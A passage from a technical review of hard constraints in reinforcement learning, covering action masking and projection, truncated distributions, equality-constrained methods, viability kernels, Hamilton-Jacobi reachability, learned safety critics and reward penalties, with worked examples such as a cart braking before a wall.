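where r increases with distance and approaches 1 without reaching it. Different raw outputs always give different actions, so the gradient does not vanish in any direction. The price is that the network can approach the boundary but never reach it, and the best action under a constraint often lies exactly there. Schneider and Kuhn tested the method on decision problems such as choosing an investment portfolio, and not on reinforcement learning. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) uses a related ray-scaling step in robot policies that build up each action through a series of small corrections. It kept every step within the limits in simulation and on real robots, but people had to specify those limits by hand.

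For continuous actions, the counterpart of masking is to cut off the policy's probability distribution outside the allowed set and rescale the rest. If Z is the probability that a raw action is allowed, each allowed action's density becomes π(a|s)/Z. Z is hard to compute unless the allowed set has a simple shape, so earlier work left it out of the gradient, which is the same mistake as masking the sample but not the gradient. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, approximated Z with boxes fitted inside and around the allowed set. They ran two standard algorithms ten times each on three simulated tasks. In both navigation tasks, agents trained without Z struggled or failed to learn, while agents trained with approximate or exact values did much better. Results on the third task, stabilising a quadrotor,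 were more mixed, and leaving Z out worked slightly better for one algorithm with one type of constraint.

A simpler way to sample from the truncated distribution is to draw raw actions until one is allowed. This only requires testing whether each action is in the set, but it can take very long early in training. In the one-motor example, a raw output of 3 would require about 30,000 draws on average. Stolz and colleagues stop after a fixed number of draws and switch to a slower method with a bounded running time. ARAM, the algorithm Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) present in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, instead penalises each rejected draw, so that the policy gradually moves into the allowed set.

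### How the methods compare

Hung and colleagues compared ARAM with four other methods on simulated robots and two resource-allocation problems, routing network traffic and redistributing rental bikes. DPre+ and SPre+, both from *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023), use projection with a penalty. NFWPO is the Frank–Wolfe method, and FlowPG uses a generative model trained beforehand to produce allowed actions. Every method had a final projection step, so no forbidden action reached the simulator during testing. The table gives the share of raw actions that were allowed, averaged over five training runs.

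| | DPre+ | SPre+ | NFWPO | FlowPG | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | 35% | 78% | 97% | 78% | 78% |
| Four-legged walker (Ant) | 41% | 29% | 99% | 83% | 100% |
| Network traffic | 0% | 4% | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| Bike sharing, five stations | 13% | 31% | 84% | 68% | 77% |
| Seconds per million actions (HalfCheetah) | 212 | 254 | 180 | 211 | 57 |

The projection methods relied heavily on the backstop, and in network traffic they needed it for almost every action. They also had poor returns on the resource-allocation problems. The Frank–Wolfe method and FlowPG mostly kept their raw actions within the limits but did not always achieve high returns. ARAM learned fastest overall, although the Frank–Wolfe method had a higher share of allowed actions on several tasks.

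Hung and colleagues also added a projection to FOCOPS, an algorithm for soft constraints on expected cost. On the four-legged walker, the combination earned a return of about 3,060, compared with 5,000 for ARAM, and only 26% of its raw actions satisfied the constraint. Both systems' executed actions obeyed the constraint, so the difference in return comes entirely from what they learned.

### Equality constraints

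Some action constraints are equations. In a power grid, for example, generation must match demand plus losses at every moment. Suppose two generators must together supply 100 MW. The allowed pairs of outputs lie on a line, which has no area, so a random pair satisfies the equation with probability zero. Even with a tolerance of 0.1 MW, if each output is drawn at random between 0 and 100 MW, the pair satisfies the equation only about 0.2% of the time. The grid task that Ding and colleagues built has 28 equations. If each held independently with that probability, a random action would satisfy all of them less than once in 10<sup>75</sup> tries, which makes it impractical to draw random actions until one is allowed.

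Their algorithm, RPO, uses the equations to reduce the number of values the policy network must choose. It adapts the generalised reduced gradient, a classical optimisation method, and splits the action into free components a<sub>F</sub> and dependent components a<sub>D</sub>, with one dependent component per equation. The network outputs only the free components, and a solver computes the dependent ones. With two generators that must produce 100 MW in total, the network chooses the first output and the second is 100 MW minus the first. In the grid task, the 28 equations leave 14 of the 42 adjustable quantities free.

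The network also has to learn how its choices affect the dependent part. If the equations are h(a<sub>F</sub>, a<sub>D</sub>) = 0, then

$$\frac{\partial a_D}{\partial a_F} = -\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial a_D}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial h}{\partial a_F}.$$

For the two generators this is −1, since each extra megawatt from the first means one less from the second. Suppose the first costs €20 per megawatt-hour and the second €30. If the gradient of the reward includes only the first generator's cost, it is −20, and training would wrongly reduce that generator's output. Including the effect on the second gives −20 + (−1)(−30) = +10, so the network learns to use the cheaper generator more.

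RPO then corrects any violated inequalities. If the network sets the first generator to 30 MW, the solver sets the second to 70 MW, which is 10 MW over its limit of 60 MW. RPO raises the first and lowers the second in small, matching steps until they reach 40 and 60 MW. These steps keep the balance exact if the equations are linear, but if they are nonlinear, like those of a real grid, the steps must be very small to stay close to balance. A penalty during training pushes the network's outputs towards the allowed set, so that fewer corrections are needed.

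Ding and colleagues compared RPO with three algorithms designed for soft constraints and with the same learner using the penalties but neither the solver nor the corrections. The results below are averages over ten runs, and the error is the largest violation of an equality constraint by an action in a single step.

| Task | Return: RPO | Return: penalties only | Return: best soft-constraint algorithm | Error: RPO | Error: penalties only |
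|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 200 | 41 | 64 | 0.0000 | 0.0487 |
| Balancing a spring pendulum | 182 | 150 | 15 | 0.0000 | 0.0078 |
| Power grid with batteries | 42 | −19 | −6 | 0.0000 | 0.1908 |

The penalties-only version is the fairer comparison because it also had access to the equations during training. It came fairly close on the pendulum but did badly on the grid. RPO violated some inequality constraints on the grid by about 0.0003, within the tolerance of 0.001 that Ding and colleagues allowed. RPO also needs someone who knows the system well enough to choose a suitable equation solver.

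### Where action constraints become difficult

Solving an optimisation problem at every step takes time, though not always much. The slowest method on the two-legged runner took about 0.25 milliseconds per action. On the grid task, training RPO took about 4,800 seconds, compared with 890 for the penalties-only version. A real controller also has a deadline for each action, so its worst-case running time matters more than the average. *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (2026), which concerns path planning rather than reinforcement learning, limits the number of solver steps to meet such a deadline. If the solver reaches the limit before converging, its answer may still violate the constraint.

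If the allowed set is not convex, projection can also make the action jump. Suppose a car must pass an obstacle on the left or the right, so its steering command must be at most −0.5 or at least 0.5. Projection turns a raw output of 0.01 into 0.5 and −0.01 into −0.5, so a tiny change in the network's output makes the car steer the other way. Stolz and colleagues can approximate such a set with a collection of boxes, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of action components.

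Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, learn the shape of the set of allowed actions instead. They train one network to turn arbitrary inputs into allowed actions, spread as evenly as possible over the whole set, including disconnected parts. A second network then learns which input to give the first. This outperformed projection and Lagrange-multiplier methods on a robot arm among obstacles and on a path-planning task, but the first network can make mistakes, and Theile and colleagues do not claim a guarantee. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) uses an exact formula to keep the guarantee, and leaves non-convex and disconnected sets to learned mappings.

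Projection is also awkward when actions must be whole numbers. If a lorry holds ten crates and projection yields 6.5 of one product and 3.5 of another, rounding down gives 6 and 3 and leaves a space empty. With this rounding, the agent can fill the lorry only if the projected quantities are already whole numbers. *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026) solves this for inventory orders by using the projection problem's solution to decide which product gets the leftover space.

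Finally, the allowed set often changes with the state. An engineer can build a fixed box into the network once, but must recompute a changing set at each step. This takes little computation for a battery's charging limits but can take a lot when the set comes from a state constraint, because the set then depends on predictions of each action's effects. The set can also be empty, as it sometimes was on the chiller plants, and then neither a mask nor a projection can produce an allowed action.

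## Constraints on states: violations that become unavoidable before they happen

An agent under a state constraint can run out of allowed actions before it has violated the constraint. The action that made the violation unavoidable may have come many steps earlier, so a mask or projection that considers only the next step can act too late.

### A cart in front of a wall

Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall at speed v, the wall is a distance d away, and the brakes can slow the cart by at most a. The shortest distance in which it can stop is v²/(2a), so it can avoid the wall only if

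$$v^2 \le 2ad.$$

At 10 m/s, with brakes that slow it at 5 m/s², the cart needs 10 m to stop. If the wall is 9 m away, the cart has not yet violated the constraint, but even if it brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall about 1.4 seconds later at √(100 − 90) ≈ 3.2 m/s. The controller braked only a tenth of a second too late, the time the cart takes to cover one metre at 10 m/s.

The delay between mistake and violation grows with speed. At 30 m/s the cart needs 90 m to stop. If it starts to brake 89 m from the wall, it hits the wall 5.4 seconds later, again at 3.2 m/s. A controller that acts ten times a second will have taken more than 50 correct actions between the mistake and the impact. A learning algorithm that registers the violation only at the impact has to work out that the mistake came before all of these actions.

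Checking only one step ahead hardly helps. Suppose a mask removes every action that would make the cart hit the wall within the next tenth of a second. At 10 m/s, the mask has no effect until the wall is about 1 m away, and full braking from there only lowers the impact speed to 9.5 m/s.

The same thing happens in slower systems. At the liquefied-gas plant in *SafeOR-Gym*, an order due in the evening may already be impossible to fill at noon if the plant can't produce enough in the remaining hours.

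### The viability kernel

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses a concept from control theory called the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can keep satisfying the constraint forever. For the cart, the kernel contains every combination of distance and speed with v² ≤ 2ad. States outside the kernel either already violate the constraint or, like that of the cart at 9 m, make a violation unavoidable.

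If an agent leaves the kernel, it will violate the constraint sooner or later, whatever it does. If it stays inside, it never violates the constraint, because the kernel contains no violating states. A hard state constraint is therefore equivalent to a limit on each action:

$$A(s) = \{\, a : \text{the next state lies in the kernel} \,\}$$

Suppose the cart can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², and the agent chooses its acceleration ten times a second. At 10 m/s and 11.5 m from the wall, the agent can safely choose anything from full braking to an acceleration of about 2.4 m/s². At the same speed and 10 m from the wall, only full braking is safe. A(s) is never empty inside the kernel, since by definition some action keeps the agent there.

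Massiani and colleagues describe the constrained task as essentially an unconstrained MDP inside the kernel. They also prove that a large enough finite penalty for failure makes the optimal policy stay there. Masking and projection work as they do for any action constraint if the kernel is known. For the cart, a line of algebra gives it. For a walking robot or an aircraft there is usually no formula, so finding the kernel is most of the difficulty. Barrier functions and predictive filters, two other tools from control engineering, typically use a smaller set that is easier to certify.

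### Tracking the worst moment

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for computing the kernel. It starts from a function h(s) that is positive when the state violates the constraint and negative otherwise. For the cart, h can be −d, which becomes positive if the cart passes the position of the wall. The safety value of a state is the worst value of h that the agent will meet from there on if it acts as safely as possible:

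$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t)$$

The kernel is the set of states with V(s) ≤ 0. For the moving cart, V = v²/(2a) − d. At 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall, V is −2, so the cart can stop with 2 m to spare. At the same speed and 9 m from the wall, V is +1, because the cart's stopping distance is 1 m longer than the distance to the wall.

The safety value depends only on the worst step, whereas an ordinary cost critic estimates a sum, in which a brief collision can count for less than a long series of minor breaches. The safety value also provides information before a violation, because the magnitude of h shrinks as the wall gets closer, while a cost that marks collisions stays at zero until impact.

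The worst value from now on is either the present one or the worst one still to come, so V satisfies a recursion much like the one for ordinary value functions:

$$V(s) = \max\big\{\, h(s),\; \min_{a} V(s') \,\big\},$$

where s′ is the next state. For the cart at 9 m, h is −9, but the best next state has a value of +1, so V is +1 as well. Repeated application carries a violation backwards in time, step by step, as far as the last state in which the agent could have avoided it.

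This recursion works when each state and action determine the next state. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with random transitions it estimates an expected maximum, which is little use for a hard constraint. Replacing h with an indicator that equals 1 in violation and 0 otherwise makes the recursion give the lowest achievable probability of ever violating the constraint, which is what a chance constraint limits.

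### Why learning needs a discount

Reinforcement learning algorithms find a value function by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the function's recursion. In the standard case this works because the recursion is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different guesses shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. All guesses therefore converge to the same value function.

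The safety recursion has no such factor, and it has false solutions. If V equals 100 in every state and h never exceeds 100, both sides of the equation equal 100. An algorithm can reach this solution, which implies that a violation is unavoidable from every state, and further updates will not correct it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made the recursion usable for learning by adding a discount:

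$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big\{\, h(s),\; \min_{a} V(s') \,\big\}$$

This treats each step as if it had probability 1 − γ of being the last. The new recursion is a contraction with a single solution, which approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1.

For any smaller γ, however, the boundary of the safe set moves closer to the wall, because the discounted value mixes in the strongly negative values of h from early in the braking, when the wall is still far away. At ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, the boundary at 10 m/s shifts from 10 m to about 9.3 m, so a cart at 9.5 m counts as safe although it will hit the wall at 2.2 m/s. With γ = 0.999, the boundary is at about 9.93 m, but learning is slower because differences between guesses shrink by only 0.1% per update.

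Two groups have tried to avoid this distortion. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply h by a factor that decays over time. The factor is always positive, so it changes the size of h but not its sign, and the boundary does not move. With an infinite horizon, though, the decay shrinks the margin of every safe state to zero, so a small estimation error can make any of them appear unsafe.

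Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, keep the undiscounted recursion and treat safety as a yes-or-no property. They prove that every solution, except the one that marks everything unsafe, identifies a region in which the agent can stay safe for ever, though this region may not be the whole kernel. For example, if a building has two rooms with no door between them, a solution can wrongly mark the whole second room as unsafe and still satisfy the equation. To keep the network from collapsing into the solution that marks everything unsafe, they supply it with states known to be safe. In a simple pendulum task, this did better than the discounted method of Fisac and colleagues.

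### Exact computation and its limits

With a model of the system, a computer can solve the recursion on a grid. It stores a value of V for each grid point and updates every value repeatedly until the values stop changing. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The table assumes 100 points per variable and a computer that updates a billion points per second.

| System | State variables | Grid points | Time for one sweep |
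|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 2 | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10 microseconds |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 17 minutes |
| Drone in three dimensions (simplified) | 9 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 32 years |
| F-16 fighter | 16 | 10<sup>32</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> years |

At four bytes per value, the six-dimensional grid takes 4 terabytes. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used grid methods in practice on systems with at most six dimensions. Some methods have handled up to ten dimensions in published examples by exploiting structure in the system, such as nearly independent parts.

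A coarser grid is too imprecise. Ten points per variable reduce the nine-dimensional problem to a manageable billion points, but a grid that covers distances of up to 100 m then has points about 10 m apart, which is the cart's entire stopping distance at 10 m/s.

### Learned safety values

A neural network can replace the grid. The agent acts, records each transition, and computes the right-hand side of the discounted recursion from the network's current estimates. Training moves the network's output for the recorded state and action towards that number. The algorithm needs no model and processes only states the agent has visited. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses this method for cars because grid methods don't scale.

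Fisac and colleagues learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Later methods in the survey by Ganai and colleagues handle up to 112 variables, most of them laser scanner readings. These results show that the algorithms can run on systems of that size, but not that they find the kernel accurately. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the error of learned values against a numerical solution on a classical benchmark, but this is possible only for problems small enough to solve numerically.

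Many algorithms also estimate the safety value of the agent's current policy instead of the best possible one. The resulting set of states classified as safe is at most as large as the kernel and can be much smaller. For example, a cart that never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the algorithm would classify the cart as doomed at that speed with 15 m left. If the agent then avoids such states, it may never discover that braking harder would have stopped it in time.

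Where errors occur matters more than their average size. An error of half a metre is harmless when the cart is 50 m from the wall, but at 9.5 m it can turn a true value of +0.5 into an estimate of zero, and the cart crashes. An agent rewarded for arriving quickly will tend to seek out states where such a small error causes a crash, since the fastest way to the wall is to drive at full speed and brake at the last moment.

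*Safe Score Matching* formalises this. If the critic's estimates are never off by more than ε, it can misclassify an unsafe state as safe only if the true value is between 0 and ε. Accepting only states and actions with estimates below −ε prevents these errors. With ε at half a metre, the cart would start braking between 10 and 11 m from the wall.

This remedy has two problems. The first is that nobody knows ε, and *Safe Score Matching* lists the lack of such a bound as its main limitation. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues note that methods that correct actions with a learned critic would need a perfect critic for their formal guarantee to hold. The second is that the stricter set may not be self-sustaining. A cart at 10.2 m can still stop, but its estimate may be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3, so the stricter rule may reject every action. Castellano and colleagues therefore hold that approximation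 does not preserve the ability to stay safe for ever, even with a cautious threshold.

### Safe Score Matching

The set of safe actions can also be split into separate parts, as when the car has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Policies for continuous actions usually sample from a normal distribution, which has a single peak, so they either concentrate on one side or give some probability to actions that hit the obstacle.

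*Safe Score Matching*, published in September 2026, instead uses a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action in several small steps (here five). Such a policy can put probability on both sides and little in between. Training uses reward critics and a safety critic that learns through the discounted recursion. When the safety critic's estimate for the current state is zero or below, training pushes the policy towards the actions with higher returns among those whose estimates are also zero or below. Otherwise, it pushes the policy towards actions with a smaller worst violation, just as a cart that can no longer stop in time should still brake.

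The recursion needs the minimum over all actions, which the algorithm approximates by comparing eight candidates, one drawn from the policy and seven random variations of that action. The critics guide only training, and the finished policy acts without any check, so its safety has to be tested empirically.

One comparison with other methods used two simulated robots with a speed limit. The cost is the number of steps, out of 1,000, on which the robot exceeded that limit. RESPO and RAC are earlier reachability methods, while CAL and ALGD aim only to keep the mean cost below 25. The figures are means over five training runs.

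| Method | Two-legged runner: reward | Two-legged runner: cost | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe Score Matching* | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| RESPO | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| RAC | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| CAL | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |

RESPO trained for ten times as many steps as the others. RAC's high cost on the runner comes from two of its five runs, in which its Lagrange multiplier fell to about zero and the robot then broke the limit at almost every step. Nominally the same hard constraint can thus produce very different policies. A speed limit probably tests foresight only mildly, because a simulated robot can usually slow down within a few steps.

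The main tests were three harder tasks in simulated flight. In one, a nine-variable drone must reach a target without hitting the ground or leaving its workspace. The standard version, which uses eight candidates, violated the constraint in 2.2% of 500 test episodes. With 32 candidates it had no violations, though the drone ended up further from its target. Both tests used the same 500 starting states, so the earlier violations were avoidable. However, zero violations in 500 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, and another version with 32 candidates but larger random variations violated the constraint in 0.8% of episodes.

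On the F-16 task, the method stabilised the aircraft more often than its rivals, and the two closest rivals misclassified more unsafe starting states as safe than it did. It did less well on the task where a drone moves in a vertical plane and must follow a path that repeatedly approaches the limit. It classified the fewest states as safe on that task, and RESPO's classifications were more accurate and less cautious. This fits the idea that learned safety values are least reliable near the boundary.

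### Disturbances and incomplete observation

So far, the next state has depended only on the agent's action. In practice wind, slopes and other people also affect it. If engineers can bound the disturbance w, they can ask for safety in the worst case:

$$V(s) = \max\big\{\, h(s),\; \min_{a} \max_{w} V(s') \,\big\}$$

The disturbance is assumed to be the most harmful one possible for whatever action is chosen. Allowing for it can shrink the kernel but never enlarge it. If a downhill slope may pull the cart forward at up to 1 m/s², only 4 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, and the cart needs 12.5 m to be sure of stopping from 10 m/s. If the slope may pull at more than 5 m/s², no distance guarantees that the cart can stop.

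Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy against such an opponent. Their value function combines reward and safety by capping the expected return at the current policy's safety value (here, positive means safe). If an action would make a violation unavoidable, the cap is negative, so no amount of reward can make that action attractive. They prove that, for problems with finitely many states and under certain conditions, learning converges to the best policy that never leaves the kernel.

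A neural version of the method was tested on 11 simulated tasks, with 1,500 runs per task, while a second network tried to push the robot into violations. The mean violation cost was 0.00 on seven tasks and at most 0.03 on the rest. A safety filter was about as safe on most tasks but much more cautious. On the one-legged Hopper, the filter's reward was 1,170, compared with 3,267 for the new method.

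These figures are very low for learned policies, but they aren't zero. If each failure counts as 1, a mean cost of 0.03 corresponds to about 45 failures in 1,500 runs. Rao and colleagues state that the proof no longer holds once networks replace exact tables. The theory also requires multiplying the safety margin by a large constant, which can make training unstable, so in practice they tune the constant by hand.

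Planning for the worst case can be excessively cautious, as Ganai and colleagues note, and it requires a bound on the disturbance. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so a strong enough gust is always possible, though very unlikely, and there may be no state from which the agent can rule out a violation. At best, the agent can keep the probability of a violation low, which turns the hard constraint into a chance constraint.

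Rao and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the full state, as do Ganai and colleagues in their survey. A cart with imprecise sensors must allow for the worst state that fits its readings. The table adds difficulties one at a time.

| What the cart must allow for at a measured 10 m/s | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 m |
| A slope that may pull it forward at 1 m/s² | 12.5 m |
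| Also a speed reading that may be 0.5 m/s too low | 13.8 m |
| Also a distance reading that may be 0.5 m too high | 14.3 m |
| Also brakes that respond after 0.2 seconds | 16.9 m |

These margins work because each error has a known limit, but some missing information has no such limit. When a car passes a parked van, its camera image is the same whether or not a child is about to step out from behind the van. The state with the child may lie outside the kernel and the state without the child inside it, but a policy that acts on the camera image has to choose the same action in both. It can rule out a collision only by always driving slowly enough to stop for a child, even though there usually isn't one.

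## Penalising violations in the reward

Reachability methods learn a safety value alongside the expected return. A simpler approach is to subtract a number p from the reward at every violation and leave the learning algorithm unchanged:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - p\,c(s,a),$$

where c is 1 if the step causes a violation and 0 otherwise. The data-centre cooling policy and the racing drone both learned from penalties of this kind.

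In theory, whether a large enough penalty p solves the problem depends on the constraint. If the agent must avoid a set of failure states altogether, a finite p is enough under fairly mild assumptions, but for some limits on expected cost, no p leads to the right policy.

### Limits on an average

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. The agent tries to earn a high reward but must keep the average of a second signal at zero or above.

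| State and action | Reward | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left, move right | 1 | −1 |
| Right, stay (the only option) | 1 | 1 |

Suppose γ = 0, so only the first step counts, and the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75. If q is the probability that it stays when it starts there, the second signal averages 0.25 − 0.75(1 − q), which is at least zero only if q is at least 2/3. The average reward is 0.25 + 0.75(1 − q), which falls as q rises, so the best policy stays with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5.

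Adding w times the second signal to the first gives a single reward. Moving right from the left state then earns 1 − w, and staying earns 0. If w is below 1, the agent always moves, and the second signal averages −0.5. If w is above 1, it always stays, and its average reward is only 0.25. If w is exactly 1, every value of q is equally good, so the reward does not favour 2/3.

Choosing a different reward would not help. An MDP with one fixed reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, and the only deterministic policies here are "always stay" and "always move". Any reward that makes q = 2/3 optimal also makes both of these optimal.

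Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with equal probability, Alice does equally well with any strategy, including always playing rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. The weight w corresponds to Bob's strategy. At w = 1 all policies have the same total, but the second signal averages zero only at q = 2/3, where changing w would not change the total.

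The best q also depends on where the agent starts, because starts on the right leave slack in the constraint that starts on the left can use. If the agent starts on the left 60% of the time, the best q is 1/3. If it starts there 50% of the time or less, it should always move. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses the same two states to show that no stationary policy is best from every start, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one.

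Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a task that runs indefinitely. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The agent can solve the task by choosing between its two options with equal probability at each step, because it then spends a third of its time in each place.

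No fixed weights lead the agent to this policy. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and a region's weight for each step in that region. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent settles in that region permanently. If both are 1, all policies earn the same reward.

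Their remedy is to keep changing the weights while the agent operates. During training, the policy receives the weights as extra inputs and learns what to do for each combination. During operation, a rule updates the weight λ<sub>i</sub> of each region:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(c_i - f_i)\big\},$$

where c<sub>i</sub> is the required share of time, f<sub>i</sub> is the share the agent has just spent there, and η is a step size. A region's weight rises while the agent is neglecting it, until the policy sends the agent there. The agent thus switches between policies, none of which would meet the requirements alone.

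The weights record how far behind the agent is. This memory lets even a deterministic agent solve the task by repeating six steps: base, first region twice, base, second region twice. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that their method meets the requirements in the long run with probability one, provided some policy can meet them with a margin. In a simulated task with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. But the guarantee covers only long-run averages, so it allows any number of shortfalls along the way.

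These examples bear on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out exactly which preferences the claim covers. One condition is independence, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C.

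A limit on mean cost can reverse the preference between two options when each is mixed with the same third option. Suppose the mean cost must stay below 25. Option A earns 1 at a cost of 20, B earns 10 at a cost of 30, and C earns and costs nothing. A is better than B because B exceeds the limit. But a coin toss between B and C earns 5 on average at a mean cost of 15, while one between A and C earns only 0.5, so the toss with B is better. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) proves that fixed rewards are insufficient for a broader class of problems that includes constrained MDPs. It recasts these problems as a game in which a second player keeps changing the reward.

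### Avoiding failure altogether

Massiani and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion for tasks where the agent must never enter a set of failure states. They assume that each state and action determine the next state, that rewards are bounded, and that the agent starts inside the viability kernel, so a safe policy exists. They also assume that an agent outside the kernel fails within T steps, whatever it does.

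Their argument compares the most an agent can gain by leaving the kernel with the least it can earn by staying. If each step earns between 0 and R, an agent that stays earns at least 0. One that leaves can collect at most R per step until it fails, and then pays the penalty. Leaving is therefore always worse if p exceeds

$$p^{*} = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R}{\gamma}\right].$$

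The bracketed term bounds the reward the agent can collect before it fails. Dividing by γ<sup>T</sup> offsets the discounting of the penalty, which may arrive T steps later.

Suppose the cart in front of the wall has a top speed of 30 m/s. Once it can no longer stop in time, it hits the wall within 6 seconds, or 60 steps at ten decisions per second. If each step earns at most 1, p* is about 86 for γ = 0.99 and about 6,200 for γ = 0.9. A penalty of p* is sufficient, but a smaller one may also work.

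A larger penalty does no harm at the exact optimum. A policy that stays inside the kernel never incurs the penalty, so raising p lowers only the returns of policies that fail. Above p*, every optimal policy of the penalised task is therefore safe and achieves the highest return possible for a safe policy.

This argument fails when the constraint allows some risk, because the best policy then sometimes incurs the penalty. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy chooses to fail with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of exactly 10 makes that policy optimal, but with that penalty, always failing is equally good.

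The penalty needed depends heavily on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect reward on its way to a crash. A reward that discouraged high speeds and using the thruster required a penalty of 136, because it made some safe states worse than unsafe ones.

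*Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) takes a similar approach to constraints that apply at every step. Strictly, a forbidden action would have a reward of minus infinity, but the method uses a finite value, −C, so that ordinary algorithms can handle it.

Randomness makes the choice of penalty harder. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider a preference they call "Safety First", under which any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe option. No single reward can express this, because with a penalty p, an agent will accept a failure probability somewhat below 1/p in exchange for a gain of 1.

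This doesn't contradict the theorem, because in a deterministic system a policy either fails or doesn't, so there are no small failure probabilities to accept. Some finite penalty is also enough in a stochastic MDP with finitely many states and actions, provided a safe policy exists, because the deterministic policies that can fail have a smallest failure probability. But choosing that penalty requires knowing how small this probability is.

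Shakerinava and colleagues instead use a two-part reward. The agent compares options by safety first and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties. But if every option carries some risk, the agent will give up any amount of reward for the slightest reduction in risk, so a delivery robot might never leave the depot.

Many current algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), also reward the agent for keeping its actions random, which helps exploration. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this reward, no finite penalty recovers the constrained problem exactly, because the optimal policy gives every action a positive probability. A parameter called the temperature sets the weight of this reward. If a safe action's value exceeds an unsafe one's by ten times the temperature, the policy still chooses the unsafe action about once for every 22,000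 times it chooses the safe one.

If the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, though, the most probable action in each state is safe, so engineers can train with randomness and then always execute that action. Training with randomness also leads the agent to keep its distance from constraints, because it has fewer safe actions to randomise over near them. In experiments, this made the most probable actions more robust to disturbances.

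### Late and rare failures

The results so far describe exactly optimal policies. A learning agent has to estimate returns from samples, and the size and timing of the penalty both affect how well it can do this.

With γ = 0.9, a penalty that is 50 steps away keeps only about 0.5% of its weight. A penalty of 100 counts as about 0.5, so the agent will accept a guaranteed crash in 50 steps for an immediate gain of 1. To prevent this, the penalty would have to be about 194. The cart at 30 m/s crashes about 50 steps after its mistake.

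One remedy is to raise γ. With γ = 0.99, the penalty keeps about 61% of its weight. Another is to penalise an earlier event. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot that can drive off a shelf and breaks when it hits the ground. By their formula, making the fall five times as long raises the necessary penalty from about 4 to about 295. Penalising the robot as soon as it leaves the shelf would avoid the delay. For most systems, though, identifying when failure becomes unavoidable requires knowing the viability kernel.

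Rare failures require large penalties even without any delay. If a shortcut adds 1 to the reward and fails once in a million tries, the penalty must exceed a million to make the shortcut unattractive. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses a similar argument for keeping hard constraints out of the reward.

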